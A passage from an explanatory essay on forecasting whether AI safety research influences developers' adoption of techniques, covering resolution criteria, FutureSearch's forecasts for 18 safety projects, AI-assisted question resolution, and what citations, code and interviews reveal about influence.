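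That factor overstates the evidence, because the pair attracted attention for coming out so close together. AI researchers publish thousands of papers, and some would appear within days of a similar one even if duplication were uncommon. A fairer test would be to choose techniques without knowing whether a second team had also invented them, then search for a second team for each.

A resolver must also decide what counts as the same invention. In this example, the two teams reached the same general finding by different methods, so somebody else was clearly about to publish that finding, but that doesn't mean anyone else was about to build the same classifier with the same word list. Clancy expects a similar pattern across science, with plenty of backup discoverers for the most important ideas but few for the details. A resolver should therefore assume a much shorter mean wait for a question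 about "filtering training data" than for one about a particular two-stage screen.

### Adopted techniques are a selected sample

Rates of independent invention across all papers or patents are too low for the techniques that a resolver usually has to judge. Developers adopt techniques that look useful, and more researchers work on ideas that look useful. Developers' own staff might also invent the same technique, and a count of published papers may miss their work.

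Selection alone can make duplication much more common among adopted papers than among all papers. Imagine 1,000 papers. For 900 ordinary ones, there is a 2% chance that someone else independently invents the same thing, and for 100 promising ones, the chance is 20%. The overall rate is 3.8%. If developers adopt 1% of the ordinary papers and 30% of the promising ones, they adopt 9 ordinary papers and 30 promising ones. The expected rate of duplication among those 39 is about 16%, or about four times the overall rate.

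For the March 2027 screen, with nine months left before the deadline, the ordinary rate of 2.5% per year gives a 2% chance that a rival would have arrived in time, while a mean wait of 12 months gives 53%. The resolver can narrow that range by finding out how many teams were already working on similar screens when the nonprofit's paper appeared, and how close their designs were to the one the developer used.

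## Writing resolution criteria for causal influence

People who write adoption questions can reduce the resolver's guesswork by deciding in advance what counts as influence. FutureSearch tried this in the summer of 2026, when it forecast the uptake of 18 AI safety projects. It used a forecasting tool that it sells, as an employee disclosed in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a forum post about the exercise.

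### One template for 18 projects

In late July, FutureSearch used its own research tool and four AI coding agents to find about two dozen AI safety proposals seeking donations. It kept 18 that were still open on July 31, with funding goals between $50,000 and $2.9 million, and left out projects that did not suit its question, such as public awareness projects.

Every project was assessed on whether a specified outsider would, by the end of 2028, do something costly and publicly documented that relied on work the project had produced after August 1, 2026. FutureSearch wrote a concrete version of this question for each project, specifying the actors and actions that would count. Its AI forecaster ran an average of 78 searches per project and estimated the probability at three levels of donation: nothing, part of the remaining goal, and all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

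The table shows half of the projects, with the probabilities for a donor who gives nothing. (Other donors might still give. The funded forecasts, which are higher, are meant to show what a donation would change.)

| Project | What has to happen by the end of 2028 | Probability with no donation |
|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official government proceedings cite journalism that it supported | 78% |
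| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety actors use or extend its methods | 46% |
| AI Futures Project | Its new materials are in use in two official government settings | 43% |
| ControlAI | Its campaign statements list 250 parliamentarians from outside the US | 39% |
| Transluce | Two frontier developers or government safety institutes document using its tools in official evaluations | 21% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety actors adopt two outputs of its next edition | 16% |
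| Forethought | Two official policy documents cite its new research as a basis for action | 12% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | One outside actor uses, pilots or cites its new work on proving how a model was trained | 11% |
| PauseAI US | Ten sitting members of Congress sign its public letter | 7% |

FutureSearch chose one template so that it could compare the projects, but they are only partly comparable because it also chose how many adopters each project needed. PauseAI US needs ten signatures on a single letter, not spread across several, while GPAI Policy Lab needs one adopter of any recognised kind. Lowering either threshold would raise that project's percentage without changing the project.

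### What each condition rules out

Each condition in the template removes a different way for a question to resolve yes without the research having had any influence.

Naming the organisations that count makes a question less likely to resolve positively by coincidence. If each of 200 organisations has a 1% chance of independently doing something similar by the deadline, there is an 87% chance that at least one will, so a resolver who may search all 200 will probably find a match. If the question names only five organisations, the chance is 5%.

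The criteria require a documented action that takes significant resources, which excludes credit given only out of politeness. FutureSearch does not count passing citations or social media attention, since people can give either to work they never used.

The cut-off date excludes the effects of older work. The AI Futures Project's best-known reports, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out before August 2026, so a new reference to them in a government document would not count. A donor paying for future work needs this condition because a well-known organisation will keep being cited even if it produces nothing new.

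Excluding co-authors prevents a project's use of its own work from counting as adoption. For AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects staffed largely by part-time newcomers, the criteria exclude hiring and any adoption that involves a co-author. These exclusions miss some real influence, because people take methods with them when they change jobs. If a developer hired the lead author of the nonprofit's paper to build its screen, the paper would have contributed, but the resolver would have to ignore it.

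Requiring the adopter to name the work excludes most cases of independent invention, because a developer that says it used a project's tool at least knew the tool existed. But developers sometimes cite work they found only after finishing their own, which is one reason FutureSearch also wants the adopter to risk something by relying on that work.

An adopter could meet all of these conditions without having needed the research. For example, a government institute could name Transluce's tool and rely on it for an important evaluation even though an equally good substitute was available. The template therefore tests whether the research contributed, and a funder who wants to know about but-for influence would still have to estimate what the adopter would have done without the research.

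Small differences in wording can matter as much as these conditions. The campaign group ControlAI claimed more than 125 supporters in UK legislatures and more than 30 in Canada. FutureSearch's criteria counted only sitting parliamentarians whom ControlAI listed individually, and excluded members of devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament. Part of the Canadian figure came from a party caucus of 22 that endorsed as a group. The forecaster therefore put the starting count at 120 to 130, not the 155 that ControlAI's figures suggest. An off-the-shelf AI agent given the same criteria accepted the claimed totals and gave a probability of 55%, compared with the forecaster's 39%.

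### When private use does not count

Transluce makes Docent, a tool for analysing transcripts of what AI models did during tests. In the system card (the published safety report) for its Claude 4 models, Anthropic mentioned using Docent. As of August 2026, FutureSearch had found no mention of Transluce's tools in any later system card for a flagship model from Anthropic or OpenAI. Transluce says many organisations use Docent, but for the question, an organisation counts as a user only if it reports using Docent in an official evaluation.

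FutureSearch writes in its published rationale for this forecast that many developers and institutes already use the tools privately, so use is not the "binding constraint". Two of them must also name Transluce publicly, and they tend to name the organisations that test their models rather than the software involved.

The 21% forecast is therefore the product of two probabilities: that at least two qualifying organisations use the tools, and that at least two say so if they do. If the chance of use is 95%, the chance of disclosure is 22%, and the forecast depends almost entirely on whether developers give credit. If the chance of use is only 40%, the chance of disclosure must be 53%. The published forecast is consistent with both cases, and a donor could not tell from a "no" at the end of 2028 which one was right.

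Money can also raise the forecast without making the tools more useful. FutureSearch expects that a donation to Transluce would help mainly by letting it promote standards for what developers disclose about evaluations. Developers who already use Docent would then be more likely to mention it. That may be worth funding, but it is different from getting more developers to use the tool.

In its rationales, FutureSearch calls the strict criteria the main obstacle for Forethought, whose staff already advise people at frontier developers. It says the same of Palisade Research, whose criteria require two US government documents or hearings to cite its findings explicitly. It also lowered several forecasts slightly because governments and developers are reluctant to credit outside work formally. A donor who reads these percentages as estimates of influence will underrate projects whose users don't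 publicly credit them.

### Similarity, credit, panels and scales

A question writer who doesn't want to require public credit has several alternatives. The next table applies them to the four histories behind the imaginary developer's report of March 2027, which cites a different paper. The top row gives the true answer if the target is contribution.

| Rule | Copied without credit | Invented independently | Under way, then sped up | Learned from a third party |
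|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: did the paper contribute? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The screen is similar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer names the paper | No | No | No | No |
| A panel sees public documents only | No | No | No | No |
| A panel sees the developer's records | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A panel uses a graded scale and sees the records | Crucial | None | Some | Crucial |

A rule based on similarity alone gives the wrong answer only when the developer invented the idea independently, but that may be common for popular ideas. If the question is about but-for influence, the rule also gives the wrong answer for the project that the paper sped up. A rule that requires named credit misses all three contributions. A question writer could capture the third-party case by accepting a chain of citations, in which the developer cites the variation and the variation cites the nonprofit.

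In REF 2029, the UK's next national assessment of university research, universities submit case studies of their research's effects outside academia, and panels grade them. The rules (2025) require the research to have made "a distinct and material contribution" to each effect. The university must explain how the research led to the effect and supply outside corroboration. Indirect routes count, so the third-party history could qualify. If the panel is not persuaded, it grades the case study as unclassified.

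REF 2029 defines such a contribution as one without which the effect would not have occurred or "would have been significantly reduced". This combines contribution with counterfactual difference, two of the targets that a forecast question should keep apart. A paper with an equally good substitute could contribute to an effect that would have been just as large without it. For the project already under way, panel members would have to decide whether a six-month delay is a significant reduction, and panels might disagree.

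A graded scale lets a panel record that difference. Oxfam GB's *Process Tracing*, a draft protocol for evaluating the charity's campaigns, has evaluators judge whether a campaign made a crucial contribution, an important one, some contribution, or none for which there is evidence. Independent invention and perfectly concealed copying would both receive the lowest grade, because the evaluator would have no evidence of a contribution in either case.

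Oxfam GB's final ratings also combine the size of the contribution with how fully the outcome came about. The second-highest rating covers either a crucial contribution to a partial success or an important contribution to a complete one. Nobody can recover the two judgements from the rating, though it may suit a summary for managers, so a forecaster should predict them separately. If the question needs a yes or no answer, its writer also has to set a cut-off on the contribution scale. A cut-off at "crucial" would make the answer no for the sped-up project.

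### Asking about adoption and influence separately

Instead of asking whether a developer will adopt the screen because of the paper, a question writer can ask whether a developer will adopt such a screen and, if so, whether the paper influenced it. The probabilities multiply:

P(adopted and influenced) = P(adopted) × P(influenced, given adoption).

The forecaster's 60% might be an 80% chance that developers adopt the screen multiplied by a 75% chance that, if they do, the research influenced them. A rival's 30% might be 40% × 75%, in which case the two disagree only about adoption. Or it might be 80% × 37.5%, in which case the rival expects the same adoption but believes developers will probably think of the screen themselves. Their answers to a single question wouldn't show which disagreement they have, and the March 2027 report would settle only the one about adoption.

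Splitting the question lets the adoption question resolve correctly in all four histories, so a doubtful verdict on influence affects only half of the forecast. It does not make influence easier to detect. The influence question still needs one of the rules in the table and resolves incorrectly for the same histories as before.

Forecasters have to treat the influence question as conditional on adoption. If nobody adopts the screen, the resolver annuls the question and nobody receives a score for it. Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, handles all its conditional questions this way. Geodesic did the same in its markets on research projects, where questions about a paper's citations or conference acceptance are void if the project produces no paper.

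Geodesic then averaged the probabilities to choose between projects. A commenter pointed out that this could favor a project that probably wouldn't produce a paper. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 50% chance of acceptance and a 50% chance of ten citations. Project B has a 20% chance of producing a paper, but acceptance and ten citations would then be certain. B has the higher average, 73% to 60%, but multiplying shows that A has a 40% chance of an accepted paper and B only 20%. Geodesic confirmed that its rule would pick B, but kept the rule because it was simple and such extreme cases seemed unlikely. With adoption forecasts, the same problem can arise in less extreme cases. An obscure technique that nobody else would invent has a low chance of adoption and a very high chance of influence if adopted, so averaging would score it too highly.

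### Burden of proof and annulment

The resolver of an influence question will often have little evidence either way, so the criteria must say what happens then.

Like the REF panels, the resolver could answer no unless somebody proves influence. Metaculus warns that a high burden of proof tilts a question towards no, but accepts such questions if there is a clear way to reach either answer. Forecasters can adjust for the tilt. One who believes that influence is 60% likely, and that it has a 50% chance of being proved if it occurred, should forecast 30%. But a reader may mistake the 30% for an estimate of influence.

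Annulling every unclear case distorts the results if one answer is easier to prove than the other. Suppose the research influenced ten of 20 adoptions. The resolver finds proof of influence for six of those ten, but proof of independent invention for only two of the other ten, because it is hard to show that nobody read a paper. The resolver then annuls the other 12 questions and records six yeses and two noes, so the research appears to have influenced 75% of the adoptions when the true figure is 50%.

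In the extreme case, no evidence could establish a no, so the question can realistically only resolve yes or be annulled. Metaculus says that such questions create bad incentives. Forecasters are scored only if the question resolves yes, so their best forecast is 100% whatever they believe.

Metaculus leaves a question unscored in two cases. It resolves the question as ambiguous if nobody can tell what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. A question about where a developer's screen came from would be ambiguous if the developer credited no one and the origin was unknown. Metaculus could annul a question if the developer merges with another before the deadline and the criteria don't say how to treat mergers. Its *Question writing* guide advises authors to think through such edge cases and to add fall-back criteria in case a source disappears.

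A third option is for the resolver to answer yes if influence is more likely than not, starting from an estimate of how often others would have invented the technique. This avoids both the bias towards no and the selective annulments, but its verdicts can look confident even when the evidence is weak. The resolver should publish the probability along with the verdict so that scorers can account for the uncertainty.

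The criteria should also list beforehand what evidence would count for or against influence. Oxfam GB has its evaluators write a "causal story" for each rival explanation, then specify what they would expect to find if it were true and if it were false. The best evidence is what Oxfam GB calls a "signature" in its protocol, such as wording from campaign materials that reappears in an official policy. Oxfam GB's evaluators make these lists after a campaign has run, but a forecaster needs the list before forecasting. Writing it early also makes it harder for a resolver to treat whatever evidence turns up as a sign of influence.

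### Who resolves the question

Detailed criteria can't cover everything. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* describes a choice between writing the details up front and stating principles along with a procedure for settling the details later. Detailed rules suit adoption, because a question writer can list developers, dates and features. Influence needs more judgement, because nobody can list every way an idea might spread.

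For some of its most important questions, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, a named person or group whose decision is final. This makes questions less likely to go unresolved, but forecasters must then predict the council's judgement as well as the event. The members should have no stake in the answer. The nonprofit would like a yes because it helps with fundraising, while a developer may prefer a no in order to look original.

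Language models can do part of the work of resolving questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch (2026) had three AI agents resolve 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, with a different model to break ties. A human expert then resolved 100 of the questions, taking 13 minutes each on average, and found four mistakes. From this the researchers estimate that the AI resolutions are about 95% accurate, with a plausible range of roughly 90% to 98%.

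The mistakes matter more for forecasts of adoption than that figure suggests. Two of the four were on questions that the system should have annulled, and the sample had only three such questions. The three main agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. They also struggled to confirm that something obscure had not happened. On a question about additions to a US sanctions list, they treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had been added, and got the answer wrong.

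Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, found the same weakness in three older and smaller models. Voting together, they resolved 83% of 1,189 questions correctly, but only 58% of the 50 questions about companies. All three wrongly answered that the actor Glen Powell had not hosted a television show, because the articles they received did not mention him. A developer that uses a technique without credit leaves the same kind of gap in the sources.

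Kota suggests using disagreement among models to decide which questions need a human. When the models agreed and were confident, which happened for 47% of questions, they were right 98% of the time. When they split two to one, they were right 58% of the time. This approach could work well for questions about adoption but fail badly for questions about influence, because several models that read the same public documents would all find no mention of the nonprofit's paper and confidently answer no.

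Models also do fairly well on contested questions. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 disputed questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and the best matched the final ruling 90% of the time. Holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on those rulings, so a match does not prove that the model was right. One dispute was over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, a much clearer term than "use of a method". He had appeared in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders with more than $200 million of bets between them could not agree on whether that counted.

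All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better at finding and reading public documents. But the studies covered only whether something had happened, not why, and even a model that reads perfectly can't consult records that a developer keeps private. It is sensible to have models search for adoptions and people judge whether the research influenced them.

### The running example as a two-part question

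To replace "because of the paper" in the forecaster's question, the question writer must first say what is new about the nonprofit's method, since developers were already filtering their data in simpler ways. Suppose the new idea is to combine the classifier with a word list, so that documents containing a listed word face a stricter threshold.

*Adoption question: between February 1, 2026 and December 31, 2027 (UTC), will at least one of the five developers use such a screen for the first time?*

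- A screen counts if a classifier scores individual documents for dangerous content, a word list makes the threshold stricter for some of them, and the developer removes the documents that fail before training. The list and the classifier need not be the nonprofit's own.
- Use counts if the developer applied the screen to the training data of a model that customers could use by the deadline. Experiments do not count.
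- The resolver accepts the developer's publications, or the developer's written confirmation to the panel in confidence, until March 31, 2028. Without either, the answer is no.

*Influence question: if so, did the nonprofit's paper contribute to at least one of those adoptions?*

- The paper contributed if someone who chose or built the screen used its ideas, results or code, or used other work that had drawn on them. Merely having read it is not enough. It doesn't matter whether the developer needed the paper, or whether the person who used it was a former author whom the developer had hired.
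- Three named people decide by June 30, 2028, with named substitutes. None may work for or receive money from the nonprofit, its funders or the five developers, and none may have forecast on the question.
- Evidence for a contribution includes design notes that refer to the paper or to work based on it, copied settings or mistakes, and engineers' accounts of what they used. Evidence against it includes notes showing a finished design from before the paper circulated, and records that trace the word-list idea to another source.
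- Each panel member writes down a probability before the three confer, and may revise it afterwards. The answer is yes if the median of the final probabilities is above 50%, and no otherwise. The panel publishes the median.
- The panel annuls the question if the answer to the adoption question is no, or if it can't assemble three members. Thin evidence is not a reason to annul.

The influence question covers every adoption that counted, because the original question required only one influenced adoption among the five developers. If it covered only the earliest adopter, multiplying the two probabilities would no longer answer the original question.

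Accepting confidential confirmation solves part of the problem that FutureSearch had with Transluce, because a developer can admit to using a screen without saying so publicly. The adoption question still resolves no if a developer refuses to answer, so it partly measures how open developers are.

Suppose the forecaster answers 80% on the adoption question and 75% on the influence question, and the March 2027 report describes a screen with a word list. The adoption question resolves yes, for a Brier score of 0.04. If the developer tells the panel nothing more, the panel has only the report, the paper it cites, and its own estimate of how many other teams were close to the same idea. It might settle on a 40% probability of influence, which resolves the influence question as no, for a score of 0.56. That verdict would be wrong if the engineers had copied the method, but readers could see from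 the published 40% how unsure the panel had been.

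## What citations show about influence

A panel that has only the March 2027 report must decide how much to infer from its reference list, which includes another paper but not the nonprofit's. Authors sometimes cite work that did not influence them and sometimes omit work that did. Researchers have studied the first error mostly in academic papers and the second mostly in patents.

### Credit without influence

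The people best placed to know which references mattered to a paper are its authors, so Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, asked them. In 2018 they emailed 63,049 authors of papers published in 2015. About 15% completed the survey, and these 9,380 authors classified 17,154 of their own references by how much each had influenced the research choices in their paper. They had five answers to choose from:

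- Very minor: the paper would have been very similar without the reference.
- Minor: it influenced a small part of the paper, such as a few sentences in the discussion.
- Moderate: it influenced an important part, such as an additional analysis.
- Major: it influenced a core part, such as the choice of theory or method.
- Very major: it motivated the entire project.

Excluding self-citations, about 54% of the references had minor influence or less, and 17.6% had major or very major influence.

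The lowest step is close to a but-for question, since it depends on what the paper would have been like without the reference. The other steps depend on which part of the paper the reference affected. An author who used one of two interchangeable methods could reasonably give a low answer or a high one, so the survey doesn't measure contribution alone.

A citation of a famous paper is stronger evidence of major influence than a citation of a little-known one, though even most citations of famous papers don't indicate it. The estimated chance of major influence was about 6% for a reference with a single citation, 16% for one with 1,000 citations and 21% for one with 10,000. In many fields the chance hardly changed between zero and 100 citations, a range that probably includes most papers.

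*Status drives how we cite* (2020), an earlier version of the article, reports when the authors found their references. They found about 58% before the project or in its early stages, such as design and data collection, and the rest during analysis, drafting or peer review. On the five-point scale, references found during drafting had about one point less influence than those found before the project began. A reference list doesn't show these dates, so a resolver can't tell from it whether the engineers found a paper before or after they built their screen.

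Authors also cite works they haven't read. *Measuring academic influence* (Zhu, Turney and colleagues, 2015) reports other researchers' estimate that authors read only 20% of the works they cite. The estimate is based on how often the same misprints recur in reference lists. The paper also mentions a nonexistent paper attributed to the computer scientist Gerard Salton, which more than 300 papers have cited.

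Zhu and colleagues asked authors to name the key references in their own papers, then trained a model to predict the answers. The most useful predictor was how often the body of the paper mentioned the reference. A resolver can count mentions without asking the authors. A paper that the developer discusses repeatedly while explaining its own method probably mattered more than one that appears once in a list of six references.

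### Influence without credit

Some work becomes so familiar that people stop citing it. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (2023) gives the example of physicists, who constantly discuss general relativity but rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper. The study uses machine learning to find passages that clearly credit a discovery without citing the paper behind it. If the nonprofit's method gets a name, a resolver should search for the name as well as the paper.

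Patents provide more evidence about missing credit, because economists have long used patent citations to trace where companies get their ideas. A patent cites earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, to establish what is new about the invention, and these citations don't have to include everything that helped the inventor.

Roach and Cohen (2012), in *Lens or Prism?*, compared patent citations from 676 industrial research laboratories with a 1994 survey in which the laboratories' managers privately estimated how many of their projects had used research from universities, government laboratories and similar institutions. The correlations between the two measures were 0.51 to 0.87 across industries, depending on how the researchers counted citations, but only 0.14 to 0.23 across individual laboratories. Citations could therefore show that biotechnology companies used more public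 research than carmakers, but they were a poor guide to which laboratories had used it, which is what a resolver judging one developer needs to know.

The citations reflected some of the knowledge that companies had gained from publications, conferences and informal contact, but not what they had gained from consulting, contract research or joint research with academics. Citations of papers were more common where public research had suggested new projects, but not where it had helped to complete existing ones. In the imaginary case, the paper would therefore be least likely to get credit if it sped up a screen that was already under way.

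Roach and Cohen tested how well the use of public research predicted a laboratory's innovative output. The part of managers' answers about that use that citations didn't explain had roughly as large an effect as citations did. Relying on citations alone might therefore understate the influence of public research by half. They present this as an illustration and don't assume that the managers' answers were more accurate than citations, since managers may forget or misjudge what their staff used.

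Patent citations also record only some of the ideas that pass between companies. *Firm Strategic Behavior and the Measurement of Knowledge Flows with Patent Citations* (Corsino, Mariani and Torrisi, 2019) compared the citations in 12,619 European patent applications with surveys of the inventors. Inventors who had collaborated with other companies under written contracts reported relying more on outside knowledge, but their patents did not contain detectably more citations of other companies' patents. Reading patents, talking informally to people elsewhere and hiring inventors from other companies left a detectable trace in the citations, but technical conferences did not.

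The two studies don't agree about every channel. When Corsino and colleagues repeated their analysis for public research, formal collaborations did correlate with more citations, perhaps because the public institutions had patented the knowledge they shared.

A more direct measurement comes from organisations already known to have used the research. Corsino and colleagues report a 2009 study by Nelson of organisations that had developed and licensed products based on Stanford University's patents on recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different sources. More than 82% of these organisations never cited the Stanford patents in their own patents.

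### Citations that somebody else added

Patents also cite inventions that did not influence them. Corsino and colleagues describe a survey of US inventors by Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000), in which about a third of the inventors said they had not known of the cited invention before the researchers contacted them. Half said they were not very familiar with the inventions their own patents cited.

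Patent examiners, who decide whether to grant a patent, add some citations themselves. In *Patent citations as a measure of knowledge flows*, Alcácer and Gittelman (2006) found that examiners had inserted two-thirds of the citations on the average US patent and all of them on 40% of patents. In *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents*, Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat (2009) studied US patents granted from 2001 to 2003 and found that examiners added a larger share of citations in electronics, communications and computing than in other fields.

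Roach and Cohen removed examiners' citations from a later set of patents, but the remaining citations of patents were no better at tracking the use of public research. Lawyers add citations on behalf of their clients, and companies vary in how much they cite for legal reasons. Applicants in the United States risk losing a patent if they withhold prior art they know about. Corsino and colleagues found that inventions with a US patent application had 1.68 more citations from the applicant than those without one, a difference equal to 85% of the average.

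*Beyond the front page* (Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of patent lawyers which suggests that a citation in the body of a patent is 19% to 44% more likely to have come from the inventor than one that the front page attributes to the applicant. About three-quarters of the citations found in the text did not appear on the front page. As with academic papers, a resolver learns more from the passage that explains the invention than from the official list of citations.

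### What AI developers' documents can show

These error rates may not apply to AI developers, whose rates could be higher or lower. Teplitskiy and colleagues surveyed 15 academic fields, not including computer science, and asked about influence on research papers, not on products. The patents Roach and Cohen studied date from the early 1990s, and those Corsino and colleagues studied date from 2003 to 2005. Patent law shaped what the applicants cited. No examiner reviews a report on a new AI model, and its developer has no comparable duty to list prior work, which might make missing credit more common. On the other hand, Roach and Cohen found that laboratories with more PhD scientists cited more public research than their reported use of it would predict, and AI developers employ many PhD scientists.

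How much a citation shows also depends on the kind of document. Researchers have room in a paper to explain where their method came from, and their peers expect them to. If they write that they followed the nonprofit's design, that is good evidence that the nonprofit contributed. A mention in a long list of related work is much weaker evidence. Some citations are evidence against influence, such as the one in which Anthropic's researchers called *Deep Ignorance* concurrent work. Even when a paper credits the nonprofit, the method may never have reached a product.

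Model reports, including system cards and model cards, describe models that people can use, so they are better evidence of adoption. But developers usually say little in them about where a method came from. OpenAI, for example, described the data filter for gpt-oss in a single sentence, without crediting any outside research. When a developer names an outside tool in a model report, as Anthropic did with Docent, it has probably used the tool, because there is little reason to mention unused tools in a short report.

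Code can provide stronger evidence of influence than citations. Programs often rely on packages that other people wrote, called dependencies, and a file in the project usually lists them. If a developer publishes the code for its screen and that code calls the nonprofit's package, the developer has used the nonprofit's work, whether or not anyone cites the paper. The project's change history may show when an engineer added the package, which helps establish whether the developer used it from the start or tried it after finishing the screen. If the package is instead a dependency of another dependency, the nonprofit's work may have reached the developer through a third party.

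Engineers who read a paper and write their own version of its code create no dependency on the published code. Common open-source licences require anyone who redistributes the code to keep its copyright notice, but this requirement doesn't cover the ideas in the paper or code that a developer runs only on its own computers. The published code may also differ from the code that prepared the data for the commercial model.

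Acknowledgements can reveal some of the private contact that citations miss. If the developer thanks one of the nonprofit's authors for advice on filtering, the resolver knows the two sides talked but can rarely tell from the note what they discussed or when. Someone who commented on a finished draft may receive the same thanks as someone who suggested the method.

### Why companies leave credit out

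Developers may not cite research they used because naming the paper behind a screen tells competitors how to build one. In Roach and Cohen's study, laboratories that relied more on secrecy to protect their inventions cited fewer papers from public research, although their managers did not report using less of it. The difference was modest, about 12% for a one-standard-deviation increase in reliance on secrecy.

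What companies cite also depends on what a document is for. Corsino and colleagues found that inventors who had relied more on earlier patents cited more of them in patents that companies used commercially. This was not true of patents that companies did not use commercially and had filed mainly to stop rivals from patenting something similar. A developer writing a model report likewise has reasons to describe its safeguards and the model's risks, but few reasons to trace each safeguard to its source.

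A developer can also fail to credit the nonprofit without having decided to hide anything. The person who writes the report may not be the engineer who built the screen, and may not know what that engineer read. By the time the model is ready, the method may seem like common knowledge. The engineers may also cite only the oldest source, as they did in the copying history.

### How much a missing citation should count

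The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports one explanation over another. For the nonprofit's paper, it is

P(evidence, if the paper contributed) / P(evidence, if it did not).

Multiplying the earlier odds of a contribution by the ratio gives the new odds. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers cite 40% of the relevant papers that contributed to their work and 5% of those that did not. A citation would then be missing for 60% of the papers that contributed and 95% of those that did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence against a contribution, and would lower a prior probability of 50% only to 39%. The presence of a citation would be much more informative, with a ratio of 0.40 / 0.05 = 8.

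A citation can be evidence of influence even though most citations reflect little influence. Suppose 20 of 200 relevant papers contributed to a developer's work, and the developer cites 8 of those 20 and 9 of the other 180. Just over half of its 17 citations are to papers that contributed nothing, much like the 54% that Teplitskiy and colleagues found. But the developer cited 40% of the papers that contributed and 5% of the rest, so a paper that contributed was eight times as likely to be cited. The share of citations without influence depends on how many uninfluential papers there were to cite, so a resolver can't use 54% as the formula's rate of false credit.

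The next table keeps the rate of false credit at 5% and varies how often developers cite papers that contributed.

| Share of contributing papers that developers cite | Ratio if the citation is missing | Ratio if the citation is present |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 2 |
| 40% | 0.63 | 8 |
| 80% | 0.21 | 16 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 19 |

A missing citation is strong evidence against influence only where developers routinely credit the research they use. Organisations that used Stanford's patents gave credit at most 18% of the time. If developers gave credit as rarely, the ratio would be at least 0.86, and a missing citation would be weak evidence.

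The resolver should therefore choose the rates to fit the document. If a model report has no reference list and credits nobody, a missing citation has a ratio of 1, because it would be missing either way. A research paper that surveys earlier work thoroughly might cite 80% of the papers that contributed and 30% of the relevant papers that did not. A missing citation would then have a ratio of 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.29, which is fairly informative. A citation would have a ratio of only 0.80 / 0.30 = 2.7, because thorough authors also cite work they did not use.

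The March 2027 report cites another paper, which the resolver should read. If that paper came out after January 2026 and builds on the nonprofit's method, the developer may have learned the method from a third party. If it is older than the nonprofit's paper, the developer can't have learned the nonprofit's method from it, and engineers could have cited it for the classifier whether they copied the screen or invented it themselves.

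Further documents without a citation may add very little. If the developer also publishes a blog post and a research paper that don't mention the nonprofit, and one company policy or one uninformed writer explains all three omissions, the ratio remains close to 0.63. A resolver could cube 0.63 to get 0.25 only if the three omissions were independent, given whether the paper contributed.

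## What interviews and internal records show about influence

The engineers who built the screen may remember where its word list came from, even though the March 2027 report doesn't mention the nonprofit. If the developer lets the panel interview them, they can say what they read and when, who suggested the design, and what they had already built. Old emails may confirm or contradict their answers.

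The developer's engineers can guess better than outsiders what they would have done without the paper, but they can't be sure. The answer depends on whether somebody would have had the idea, whether a manager would have approved it, and whether the team would have finished in time.

Interviews are more useful for judging whether research contributed to what developers built than whether they would have built it without the research. An interviewer who needs to answer the second question should ask for facts that improve the guess. An engineer's claim that "we would have got there anyway" is an opinion, but the panel can check whether two colleagues had been working on a word list since November and had a budget until June.

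### Honest mistakes about where ideas came from

People who know how something turned out tend to misremember what they expected. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow, and later to recall their estimates. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. An engineer whose screen worked may remember that the team was always going to build it.

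People also mistake other people's ideas for their own, which psychologists call unconscious plagiarism or cryptomnesia. In the first experiments on it, Brown and Murphy (1989) had groups of four students take turns naming members of a category. Each student then tried to recall only their own answers, and afterwards to think of new ones. The Marginalian (2014) reports that 75% of the students recalled at least one answer that wasn't theirs as their own, and 70% repeated an old answer when asked for new ones. The error rate per answer was much lower, between 3% and 9% according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018).

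Some of those errors may have been guesses, because Brown and Murphy required a fixed number of answers. But later experiments found a much larger effect among people who had worked on somebody else's idea. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (2012), Perfect and Stark had groups of four students think of new uses for objects such as bricks, then write down improvements to some of the group's ideas. A week later, the students tried to recall only their own ideas and could leave blanks. On average, each student claimed 0.3 of the 12 ideas they had heard from others that nobody then worked on, and about 1.4 of every 12 they had improved. Earlier experiments by the same researchers found that the effect grew with time and persisted when they paid people to avoid it.

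People also make the opposite mistake and credit others with their own ideas. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) asked people to recall their own ideas and a partner's, and found that they credited their own ideas to the partner more often than they claimed the partner's. The study also describes an earlier experiment in which this pattern reversed for ideas that people had improved. The panel most wants to interview engineers who spent months adapting the nonprofit's idea, but they are more likely to claim it as their own than engineers who only read the nonprofit's paper.

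Students recalling uses for a brick are not much like engineers, who have notes and colleagues to remind them. The effect may also be weaker when people try hard to be original. *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism* found that participants who had to produce truly original material repeated real examples they had seen earlier, but not made-up ones. The experiments give the panel good reason to doubt an engineer's memory of who had an idea, but they don't measure how often such memories are wrong.

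### Witnesses with something to gain

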